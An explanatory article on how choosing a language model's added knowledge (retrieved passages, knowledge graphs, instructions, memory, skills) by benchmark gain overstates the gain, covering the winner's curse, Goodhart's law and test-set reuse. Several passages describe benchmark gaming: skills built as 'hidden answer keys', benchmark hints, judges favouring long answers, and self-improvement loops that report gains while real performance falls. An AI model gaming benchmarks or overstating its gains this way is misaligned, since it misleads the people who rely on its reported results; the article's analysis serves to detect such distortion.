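# How choosing a model's extra knowledge by benchmark gains can mislead

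## What does it mean to choose a model's extra knowledge by benchmark gain?

A large language model learns a fixed set of facts and habits in training, and that set has gaps. The model may know little about a regional dish and nothing about how a particular company files its invoices. Developers fill such gaps by giving the trained model extra knowledge, which can be text added to its input, facts from a database, or further training data. There is almost always more than one way to do this, and many developers choose by using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They score the model on the benchmark without the extra knowledge, then again with it. The benchmark gain is the second score minus the first, and they keep the version with the largest gain.

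This is a reasonable way to build a system, but the score can mislead when developers also use it to report how good the system is. A score can be high for reasons that have little to do with usefulness, such as a lucky draw of questions or an answer format that suits the scoring rule. Choosing the version with the highest score favors versions that benefited from these.

### What developers add

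The most familiar form of extra knowledge is the retrieved passage. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) tested a small language model on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture, one for each of 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles. The model answered 60.17% correctly unaided. They then cut the articles into short passages, used a search program to find the five most similar to each question, and placed those before the question. Accuracy rose to 93.38%.

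A knowledge graph stores the same sort of information more compactly, as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (cueca, national dance of, Chile). Poulenard and colleagues had another model extract a graph of about 135,000 links from the same articles. Giving the small model the triples closest to each question brought its score to 75.60%. The score reached 89.71% with G-Retriever, a more elaborate method that selects a connected piece of the graph and gives it to the model both as text and as a numerical summary from a small trained module.

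Instructions and worked examples tell a model how to do a task more than they tell it facts. In the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a model sees its current instruction and four of its failures, then writes four new versions. The best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher on a small set of items. Ready-made programs also search for better instructions. GEPA revises an instruction by having a model reflect on what went wrong, while MIPROv2 generates a fixed pool of instructions and searches among them. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats a set of worked examples as another thing to search over in the same way.

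Agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, can also carry memories from one session to the next. A memory system might condense past conversations into short facts or link related sessions. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such systems on three benchmarks with three models. In 90 of the 99 results, the memory system did worse than plain retrieval.

A skill is a reusable written procedure for a class of tasks, usually a folder with an instruction file and perhaps some scripts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested curated skills on 87 tasks, using 18 pairings of a model and a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points across pairings. The paper also tested three pairings in which the agents wrote their own skills first, and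 these scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills.

Finally, developers can train the model further. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems and is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Poulenard and colleagues decided against further training for their cultural questions, citing evidence that it makes a model forget what it learned earlier.

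### From a list of configurations to a reported gain

Whatever form the extra knowledge takes, the developer also has to choose settings. A configuration is one complete choice of knowledge and settings, and the developer starts by listing some to try. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) has a typical list, for a system that pulls figures out of company reports. It combines four passage lengths (256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one) with four numbers of passages (10, 20, 30 and 40), which makes 16 configurations. The list can grow quickly. Reranking, where another model re-sorts the retrieved passages, was off throughout that sweep, and trying it both on and off would make 32 configurations. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also treats the order of the passages, best match first or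 last, as a hyperparameter, which is a setting that the developer fixes and the model does not learn. Trying both orders as well would make 64 configurations.

The second step is to score every configuration and keep the best. Poulenard and colleagues did this on 500 randomly sampled benchmark questions. They tried retrieved passages of 32 to 512 tokens, in sets of 5, 10 and 25, and chose five passages of at most 512 tokens. Both values are at the edge of the range they tried, so a better pair may lie outside it. The full search would have taken too long for G-Retriever, because each new setting meant retraining the module for close to three hours per fold (one rotation of the questions between training and testing). Instead, they tuned only the retrieval part and assumed that its best settings would still be best with the trained module added back.

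The next experiments are ablations, which remove or replace one part of the system to see what it contributed. The table shows two of them beside the main results.

| What the model received | Accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 60.17 | – |
| Piece of graph, as text only | 73.10 | 12.93 |
| Closest triples, unconnected | 75.60 | 15.43 |
| G-Retriever, with a simple average in place of its graph encoder | 89.50 | 29.33 |
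| G-Retriever | 89.71 | 29.54 |
| Retrieved passages | 93.38 | 33.21 |

Without the trained module, the connected piece of graph does worse than loose triples. With a module that just averages the retrieved items, the method does about as well as the full version. So most of G-Retriever's advantage comes from training a summary on questions of this kind, and encoding the shape of the graph adds almost nothing here. A developer who looked only at the 29.54-point gain could easily have attributed it to the graph. But ablations can mislead too if they run on the same items used to pick the winner, because the full system's score still includes the luck that helped it win, while the stripped-down versions' scores don't.

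The last step is to report the gain, which is always measured against a baseline. Most of the memory systems in He and colleagues' comparison did worse than plain retrieval, though they might look fine against a model with no memory. Even a net gain combines gains on some questions with losses on others, since each memory system answered some questions that plain retrieval missed and missed some that plain retrieval answered.

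Developers also choose the benchmark, and that choice can change which source of knowledge they keep. On the 388 articles about food, G-Retriever beat retrieved passages by 93.04% to 87.37%, so a developer with a food benchmark would have kept the graph. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that much of the apparent superiority in machine learning comes from the choice of benchmark.

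### Three jobs for benchmark items

Items can be used in three ways. Training items are used to change the model or a module attached to it. Selection items, which many papers call the validation or development set, are used to choose which configuration to keep. Held-out items are used only to measure the result and play no part in any choice.

Zhang and colleagues point out that once a search has used a benchmark example, the example "no longer serves only as a measuring device". They separate two questions that a reported score might answer: which candidate did best on the items at hand, and how well the system would do on new items if someone reran the whole search and deployed the result. The two questions have the same answer only if there was no search, and readers nearly always want the answer to the second.

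Hu and Tang define a configuration's inflation as its score on the selection set minus its score on held-out items. They define the overstatement of a gain as the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out items. Suppose a starting instruction scores 62% on the selection set and 60% on held-out items, and the instruction that wins the search scores 80% and 70%. The winner's inflation is 10 points. The gain is 18 points on the selection set but 10 on held-out items, so the overstatement is 8 points.

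Researchers sometimes openly use the same tasks to select a change and to evaluate the final result. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 90 studies of AI systems that improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions, memory, skills or weights. In 54 of the studies, the final evaluation used tasks that had played no part in selection. In 14, the researchers had also selected on the evaluation tasks, for example by reporting the best score they saw. In another five, only part of the headline result came from held-out tasks, in eight the researchers didn't explain how the two sets of tasks related, and in nine there was no evaluation beyond the development tasks. The count of 54 may well be too high. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and in a random sample that people classified independently, 45% of the studies evaluated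 on separate tasks, compared with 60% in the full count.

Tuning questions can also end up in the final score without a paper saying so. Poulenard and colleagues call their 500 tuning questions held-out, but the questions come from the benchmark itself, and they don't report removing them from the final score, which covers the full dataset. The overlap hardly matters here, because even if the chosen settings scored five points too high on those 500 questions, the score over all 5,848 would rise by less than half a point, compared with a gain of 33 points. It would matter a great deal when comparing two retrieval settings half a point apart.

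The SkillsBench maintainers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This makes the benchmark better for comparing one skill with another, but it also means that the 16.6-point average gain describes only tasks on which skills make a difference. Someone adding skills to an ordinary mix of work should probably expect a smaller gain.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

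The general problem is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a reliable pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it to steer the economy. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four reasons, though they grant that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed and that the four often occur together. In their set-up, somebody wants a goal *G* but can only observe a measure *M*, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on *M*. Here *M* is the benchmark score and *G* is how well the configuration serves the people who will use it. The distinction matters in practice because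 testing on more held-out items from the same benchmark would reveal some variants of the problem but not others.

In the regressional variant, the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus random noise. If the 16 retrieval configurations were all equally good, their scores would still differ, because any benchmark is a limited sample of questions, and one would come out on top. When the configurations do differ in quality, the top scorer is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score tends to exceed its true performance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and its size depends on how many configurations are compared and on how many items. Hu and Tang describe a special case in which every proposed rewrite of an instruction is slightly and equally harmful. A loop that tests each batch on new items and keeps whatever scores better will go on accepting rewrites, reporting a gain for each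 one while real performance falls.

Held-out items deal well with regressional Goodhart. The winner scored high partly through luck on the items used to choose it, and there is no reason to expect the same luck on held-out items. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest of the four Goodhart variants to beat, because ordinary Bayesian reasoning already assumes that the true value behind an extreme score lies closer to the average.

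Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. The measure tracks the goal well enough over the range people have examined, but selecting for it leads outside that range, to cases where it no longer does. For example, among modest memory systems, those that recall more facts may well serve users better. A developer who treats this as a rule and maximizes recall ends up with a system unlike the ones for which the rule held.

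Churchill (2026), in *Recall Is Not Memory*, reports roughly this pattern in MemUse, a study that followed 40 users over four months. Across seven memory configurations, accuracy on direct questions about stored facts ranged from 19.7% to 70.1%, but user satisfaction did not change. One system recalled 78.8% of the facts when asked but brought up only 7.9% of them in conversation when they would have helped. The match is imperfect because satisfaction was flat over the whole range, rather than only at the top, and a study of 40 users could have missed a modest effect. Still, a developer choosing among the seven by recall would have gained 50 points of accuracy with no measured gain in satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, would call this the weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the goal.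 They prove that whether this form or the strong one, in which pushing further does harm, applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur.

Adding another thousand questions about stored facts to the benchmark wouldn't help here, because they would only measure recall more precisely, and the users cared about something else.

In the causal variant, the developer's intervention raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. For a language model, the equivalent might be an instruction to finish with a single letter, which makes answers easier for the scoring program to read but teaches the model nothing. Poulenard and colleagues point to another way this can happen in their own benchmark, which gives four options per question. A partly relevant fact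 can rule out the wrong options without containing the right one, but this doesn't help a user who asks the same question without options.

Length is a third way an added module can raise a benchmark score. Zhang (2026) observes in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* that a module that consumes tokens changes both what an agent knows and how much computation it spends. Zhang cites work on web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, in which the gain from added modules could disappear once the plain agent got 15 steps instead of 10 and a tidier view of the page.

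Testing on held-out items can't reveal any of this, because the new items have the same format and scoring rule, so the advantage carries over. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for graders. Suppose the AI judge that scores the selection items favors long answers, and the winning instruction gains 6 undeserved points by making answers longer. If the judge of the held-out items has half that bias, the held-out gain is still 3 points too high on average, however many items there are. Finding out whether the knowledge caused the gain takes a different experiment, such as replacing the real content with irrelevant text of the same length.

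Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in circulation, and anyone who wants developers to adopt theirs has a reason to tailor it to the benchmark. Li and colleagues warn that without safeguards, a skill becomes "a hidden answer key". Their contributors therefore write skills independently of the benchmark, and an automated check rejects any skill that contains a task's file names, special numbers or expected outputs.

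As a diagnostic, Poulenard and colleagues built a second knowledge graph with hints taken from the benchmark's own questions and answer options. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points for G-Retriever and 2.3 for loose triples, which gives some idea of how much seeing the benchmark in advance can help. They weren't trying to game the benchmark, since they disclosed the hints and said that nobody could deploy such a graph. But a less scrupulous developer could have reported the higher figures without mentioning the hints.

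If a skill contains answers to the old benchmark tasks, held-out tasks can expose this, provided they were written after the skill was finished and stay private, because the old answers won't help with them. But a skill that exploits the grader's preferences can still raise scores on every new task the same grader marks.

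## Why does the best-scoring configuration look better than it is?

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the easiest of the four to quantify. A developer can estimate how much of the winning gain is probably luck before scoring any held-out items, if they know roughly how noisy each measured gain is, how many configurations were compared and how much those configurations truly differ.

### The noise in one measured gain

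Take one configuration, with the unaided model as its baseline, and give both the same *n* questions. Then

measured gain = true gain + noise

The true gain is the average gain over every question the benchmark could have included. The noise is the difference between the measured gain and the true gain, due to the particular sample of questions and the particular run of the model. If nobody selects configurations by their scores, the noise averages out to zero.

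On each question the configuration does better than the baseline (+1), worse (−1) or the same (0). Let *q* be the share of questions on which the two outcomes differ, and Δ the true gain. The squared difference is 1 on those questions and 0 on the others, so it averages *q*, and the variance per question is *q* − Δ². Averaging over *n* questions divides this by *n*:

variance of the measured gain = (*q* − Δ²) / *n*

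Suppose that out of 400 questions, a model with the extra knowledge correctly answers 24 that the baseline got wrong and misses 16 that the baseline got right. The measured gain is 8 out of 400, or 2 points. Outcomes differ on 10% of the questions, so the variance per question is nearly 0.10, and the noise in the measured gain has a standard deviation of √(0.10/400), or about 1.6 points. A 2-point gain is only slightly larger than that. A variance of 0.10 is realistic, since Hu and Tang found variances between roughly 0.03 and 0.2 per item in their experiments with rewritten instructions.

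The noise would be much larger if the baseline and the configuration had answered different questions. At 60% accuracy, each score has a variance of 0.24 per question. The two variances would add up to 0.48, giving the difference in accuracy a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A paired comparison, in which both versions answer the same questions, subtracts twice the covariance of the two scores from that sum, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains. The covariance is large when both versions find the same questions hard, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance.

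Wang also separates two sources of noise. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and prediction noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another run. Prediction noise was usually larger in Wang's comparisons between pairs of models, so averaging several runs helps a lot. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 questions, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to reach the usual 5% significance level. Averaging lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

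However, averaging can't remove the data noise, because a configuration that happens to suit these 400 questions will suit them again on every rerun. So a developer who checks the winner by rerunning it on the same benchmark has tested for only one of the two kinds of luck.

### Shared luck and private luck

When we compare 16 configurations with the same baseline on the same questions, their gains share some of the same noise. If the sample contains unusually many questions that the unaided model gets wrong, all 16 gains go up together, which doesn't affect which configuration wins. Arbuzov (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards in *Decision System Engineering*, where a bias that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the winner.

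The rest of the noise is specific to each configuration. For example, 512-token passages might keep an answer whole that 256-token passages would have split, on a few questions that happened to be in the sample. This noise does affect which configuration wins, and it is the part that causes the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang estimate the private noise by comparing configurations with each other, which removes the baseline from the calculation. The difference between two configurations contains the private noise of both, so each contributes half the variance. In their experiments, private noise made up 44% to 60% of the total variance. Splitting the 0.10 above equally between private and shared noise gives each a variance of 0.05 per question. With 400 questions, each then has a standard deviation of √(0.05/400), or 1.12 points.

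### The best of sixteen

Suppose first that all 16 configurations are useless, with a true gain of exactly zero. The winner is then whichever one had the luckiest private noise. If one draws *K* numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest of them has an expected value that statisticians can calculate, written κ here. It is 0 for a single draw, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.34 for 64. (A common shortcut, √(2 ln *K*), is far off for short lists. Hu and Tang note that it gives 1.67 for four draws.)

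So the best of 16 useless configurations will show a gain of about 1.77 × 1.12, or 2 points. Adding two yes-or-no settings would increase the number of configurations to 64 and the gain to about 2.6 points. Keeping 16 configurations but using four times as many questions would cut the gain to about 1 point.

Usually some configurations really are better than others. Let *s* be the standard deviation of their true gains and *e* that of the private noise. Suppose the true gains are spread around zero with *s* = 1 point. The true gains and the noise are independent, so the variance of the measured gains is *s*² + *e*² = 1² + 1.12² = 2.25, and their standard deviation is 1.5 points. The highest of the 16 measured gains will be about 1.77 × 1.5, or 2.65 points.

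How much of that is real? True differences make up 1 of the 2.25 units of variance, or 44%. When both the true gains and the noise follow bell curves, the same share of any measured advantage is real on average. The winner's true gain is therefore about 1.18 points, and the other 1.47 points are luck. Hu and Tang's first proposition states this in general. With

*h* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

the winner's true advantage over the average configuration is *h* times its measured advantage, and

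expected overstatement = (1 − *h*) × κ × √(*s*² + *e*²)

The proposition assumes that no earlier decision has used the questions, so the shared noise averages to zero and drops out of the formula. On any one benchmark, that noise can still move every gain up or down by about a point.

| Questions | Spread of true gains (points) | Gain the winner shows | Its true gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
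| 400 | 1 | 2.65 | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 2.02 | 1.54 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0 | 1.97 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

A developer who moves from a 400-question benchmark to one with 1,600 questions will, on average, see a smaller gain but end up with a better system. Someone who compares two teams only by their reported gains could easily conclude that the team with the smaller benchmark did better work.

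The table also shows that quadrupling the number of questions halves the overstatement when the configurations are equally good, but cuts it by two thirds in this example when they differ. Arbuzov's formula for the same overstatement, *e* × √(1 − *h*) × κ, helps show why. More questions always reduce *e*, and they also reduce 1 − *h* when the configurations truly differ.

Selection inflates scores on real benchmarks by a similar amount. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 systems had scores. Two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and the researchers estimate, by resampling the tasks, that selection had inflated this score by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. These competing systems come from many developers and differ more from one another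 than most retrieval settings would, but the same arithmetic applies.

The 16-configuration example is probably too pessimistic because it treats each configuration's private noise as independent. Neighbors in a sweep, such as 30 and 40 passages of the same length, will tend to answer the same questions correctly by chance. If the 16 were four distinct configurations with three near-copies each, the right multiplier would be closer to 1.03 than to 1.77.

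The size of the error depends on the assumptions of bell curves and independence, but its direction doesn't. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner with the truly best configuration. The winner's score is at least as high, because it won, and its true performance is no higher. So the winner's error (its score minus its true performance) is at least as large as the truly best configuration's error. Nobody used a score to decide which configuration is truly best, so that configuration's error averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more, and that average is exactly zero only if the best configuration is certain to win.

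These ideas are much older than language models. The winner's curse gets its name from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The rule with *h* is a version of the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

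### Shrinking a measured advantage

In the formula, *h* multiplies the winner's lead over the average configuration, not its full gain over the baseline. Suppose the 16 configurations gain 5 points on average and the winner gains 7.65. The lead of 2.65 points shrinks to 1.18, which leaves an estimated gain of 6.18 points. Multiplying the whole 7.65 by 0.44 would give 3.4, but that would also shrink the 5-point average gain, which is good evidence that this kind of knowledge helps.

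The average gain of 5 points is uncertain too. All 16 gains are measured against the same baseline score, so if the baseline scored low by chance, every gain is too high by the same amount. In the example, this error is a little over 1 point in either direction. Trying more configurations wouldn't average it out, and only testing on more questions would reduce it.

The developer also needs a value for *s*, which nobody can observe directly but which can be estimated from the sweep. The variance of the 16 measured gains estimates *s*² + *e*², and the question-by-question results estimate *e*², so subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of *s*². In the example this would be 2.25 − 1.25 = 1. But a variance estimated from 16 numbers is typically off by more than a third. The 2.25 could easily have come out as 1.4 or 3.1, which would make *h* about 0.1 or 0.6 instead of 0.44. The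 bell-curve formula also tends to give too high an *h* when a few configurations are disastrous, as Hu and Tang found with some of their rewritten instructions. A developer should probably treat the shrunken gain as a rough correction in the right direction. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out, shrinking removes the bias only if the assumed spread of true values matches the real one.

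If every configuration has answered the same questions and is about equally noisy, shrinking pulls all of them toward the average by the same factor, and the winner stays the same. But the order can change when some configurations have been tested on more questions than others. Suppose one configuration leads the average by 3 points on 125 questions, and another leads by 2 points on 500. With the variances used above, the private noise is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second, so *h* is 0.2 and 0.5. The first lead shrinks to 0.6 points and the second to 1.0, so the second configuration is probably the better choice despite its lower score.

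### Keeping only positive gains

So far the developer has kept the best configuration whatever its gain. Most developers also require it to beat the baseline. This second filter stops some harmful changes, but the gains that pass it are more biased than the gains that entered it.

Hu and Tang give the simplest case, a single configuration with no competitors whose true effect is a loss of exactly one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured gain is right on average without a filter, but with the filter it gets through only when the noise exceeds the loss. This happens about 16% of the time, and the noise then averages 1.53 standard deviations. On 400 questions, where the total noise has a standard deviation of 1.58 points, such a configuration lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points but shows an average gain of 0.8 points when it gets through.

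The filter also makes shared luck matter. Over all sweeps, the baseline is lucky as often as it is unlucky, but a sweep is more likely to produce a positive gain when the baseline was unlucky. Among the sweeps that lead to a change or a published paper, shared noise therefore raises the measured gain on average. This adds very little in the 16-configuration example, because the winner beats the baseline about 97% of the time anyway. The effect is larger when only a few configurations compete or when most of them are harmful.

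The filter is still worth keeping because it improves the decisions. Without it, the harmful change in Hu and Tang's case would be accepted every time. But a reader who sees only the accepted changes needs to discount their gains more heavily.

### A score that is too high and a choice that is wrong

A developer who picks the top-scoring configuration might end up with an inflated score or the wrong configuration. These are separate harms, and *The optimizer's curse* stresses that the curse refers to the inflated score. The choice itself may have been sensible given the scores.

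*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a paper on picking the best version in randomized experiments, connects the two harms with a simple identity. The gap between the winner's score and its own true performance, minus the gap between that score and the true performance of the best available option, equals the regret, which is the performance lost by not choosing the best option. In the example with 400 questions, the truly best of the 16 configurations would gain 1.77 points on average. The winner's score of 2.65 is 1.47 points above its own true gain and 0.88 above that of the best configuration, so the regret is 0.59 points.

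This is a fairly good result for the developer. A random pick would gain nothing on average, while choosing by score gains two thirds as much as a perfect choice would. Since all 16 scores are equally noisy, no other way of using them would do better on average. Berman and colleagues also found in simulations that when the options truly differ, taking the highest uncorrected score keeps regret lowest.

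The overstatement and the regret can move in opposite directions. If all 16 configurations are useless, the overstatement is at its worst, about 2 points, and the regret is zero because there was nothing better to choose. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) tabulates the overstatement as the gaps between the options' true values grow. With three equal options, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. If each option is truly one standard deviation better than the next, the best one wins 73% of the time and the estimate is still 0.54 too high. With gaps of two standard deviations, the best one wins 92% of the time and the estimate is 0.21 too high. Because of a programming error, the original 2006 paper reported 0.22 and 0.05 instead of 0.54 and 0.21, so a developer who usually chooses correctly has more reason to distrust the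 winning score than Smith and Winkler first thought.

For searches that try one configuration after another, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define each harm formally. At every point in the search there is a current leader, the configuration with the best score on the selection set so far. Their term for the first harm is meta-overfitting, which is the same thing as the leader's inflation. The second is overtuning. They define it in terms of errors, but it is easier to follow in terms of accuracy:

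overtuning = the highest true accuracy of any leader so far − the true accuracy of the current leader

relative overtuning = overtuning ÷ (the highest true accuracy of any leader so far − the true accuracy of the first configuration)

Suppose a search has three leaders in turn. They score 61%, 67% and 70% on the selection set, and their true accuracies are 60%, 66% and 64%. The final leader's inflation is 6 points. Overtuning is 2 points, because the second leader's true accuracy was 2 points higher than the final leader's. Relative overtuning divides those 2 points by the 6-point gain in true accuracy from the first leader to the second, which gives a third. If the final leader's true accuracy were 59%, overtuning would be 7 points and relative overtuning 1.17. Any value above 1 means the final configuration is worse than the first.

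Overtuning requires that at least one leader's score be wrong, either too high or too low. If every leader's score were exactly right, each new leader would be at least as good as the one it replaced. But scores can be heavily inflated without overtuning. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, the first configuration scores 70% when its true performance is 60%, and the second scores 80% when its true performance is 65%. Inflation rises from 10 points to 15, yet the search still picks the better configuration. A gap between score and true performance doesn't affect the choice if it is the same for every configuration, however large it is. Schneider and colleagues found no overtuning in about 60% of the searches they reanalyzed.

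Neither measure of overtuning shows how good the final system is. In another of their examples, a search that tries a single configuration ends with a 35% error rate and, by definition, no overtuning. A search that tries ten has 2 points of overtuning but is obviously preferable, because its error rate is 22%. Relative overtuning can also look alarming when there was almost nothing to gain. If the best leader improves on the start by 0.2 points and the final leader is 0.1 points worse than the best, relative overtuning is 0.5. Schneider and colleagues therefore left out the searches in which true performance never improved by more than 0.1 points, about 38.5% of the total.

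For a sweep like the one over 16 retrieval configurations, overtuning depends on the order in which the developer happened to run them. Missing the truly best configuration counts as overtuning if the developer ran it before the eventual winner and it led for a while, but not if the developer ran it after the winner, because then it never led. Regret is the better measure for a sweep because it compares the final choice with everything the developer tried, in any order. Overtuning is more useful for a long search that improves one configuration step by step, where the developer wants to know whether stopping earlier would have been better.

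## How much does tuning on the test set distort ordinary machine-learning results?

The best-of-16 calculation assumed that the developer listed all 16 configurations before scoring any. In practice, people often look at a score before deciding what to try next, sometimes reusing the same questions for years. In theory, this can distort results far more. But the distortion measured in ordinary machine learning has usually been small, at least where the test set was large and the competing models clearly differed. Comparisons between configurations of extra knowledge often meet neither condition.

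### The worst case

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) compares two ways of developing *i* models and scoring them on the same *N* test items. Ignoring constant factors, the largest inflation in any model's score is √(log *i* / *N*) if researchers design every model before seeing any scores. It can be √(*i* / *N*) if they see each score before designing the next model. Going from 100 models to 10,000 raises the first figure by about 40% and the second tenfold.

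A simple trick shows how the second figure can arise. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and an analyst knows none of the answers. The analyst submits 1,000 sets of random answers, and each scores 50%, give or take half a point. The analyst then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and answers each question by majority vote across all the sets. Each set now matches the hidden answers very slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote would score about 60%, compared with about 51.6% for the best single set, but the analyst would still get 50% on new questions.

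Only the last step used the scores, so a little adaptivity is enough to distort the results. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the trick resembles what practitioners already do when they combine the models that scored well. Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* that much of the standard theory of error bars no longer holds once attempts depend on earlier scores, and they propose a safer way to run a leaderboard.

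By this reasoning, a test set could be nearly useless once the number of attempts exceeds the number of items, and some test sets have had many more attempts than items. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

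### Rebuilt test sets and Kaggle competitions

Honest researchers don't submit random answers, so the worst case may be a poor guide to normal research. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then rescored existing models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

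The pattern of the drops suggests that heavy overfitting to the old test sets did not cause them. Developers of later models built on years of published scores, so those models were more likely to be overfitted and should have lost the most. Instead, the best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, while a much older one lost 11. The ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

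That argument doesn't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score equally. But Fisher vectors, a technique that predates modern neural networks, lost 11 points on the new ImageNet images, about the same as the best network. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' accuracies matched the original ImageNet results almost exactly.

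A rebuilt test set always leaves some doubt about whether the new items match the old. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, avoids this problem by splitting each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public score throughout the contest, but the winner is determined by the private score at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Where overfitting seemed to occur, the gap was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The most popular contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting, even among the top tenth of submissions.

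The exceptions mostly had tiny test sets or non-random splits. One had 90 public test items, and another had about 4,000 items from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, which is far more than most benchmarks for extra knowledge have.

Some competitions show larger gaps. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) displays those where public and private scores diverged most, and describes M5 Forecasting as a classic case. These are the worst examples, so we can't infer from them how common such gaps are. In a forecasting contest, the public and private test data may also cover different dates, so a gap needn't come from overfitting.

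*MS MARCO* (2021) reports a check of the public leaderboard for MS MARCO, a benchmark for search systems, against private queries. The top public system ranked third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the measure. But there were 5,793 public queries and only 45 private ones, so chance alone could easily cause a drop that large. A drop in rank is also weak evidence of overfitting in general, because when many systems are nearly tied, small and equal amounts of noise will reorder them.

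### Why ordinary research stays far from the worst case

One reason is that models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have been 62%. Two models that fail on the same images also benefit when the test set happens to contain images that suit them, so trying both is little more likely to produce a lucky score than trying one. In terms of the best-of-16 calculation, most of their luck is shared and doesn't affect which one scores highest.

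Models within a single search also tend to make similar predictions. In an automatic search over network designs for CIFAR-10, the 20 top-scoring designs agreed on 97.6% of images, whereas equally accurate designs with independent mistakes would agree on roughly 94%. Configurations of extra knowledge probably benefit from this similarity too, since they all run on the same model.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of attempts needed to inflate a test score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of answer categories. They also deliberately tried to inflate a score on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Even when they used a good model's best guesses for each image, 5,000 attempts raised the score by only about 3 points.

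This protection is weaker for a multiple-choice benchmark with four options. It also only makes the answers harder to infer from the scores. It doesn't reduce the ordinary winner's curse, because the luckiest of 16 configurations gets the same lead by chance however many options each question has.

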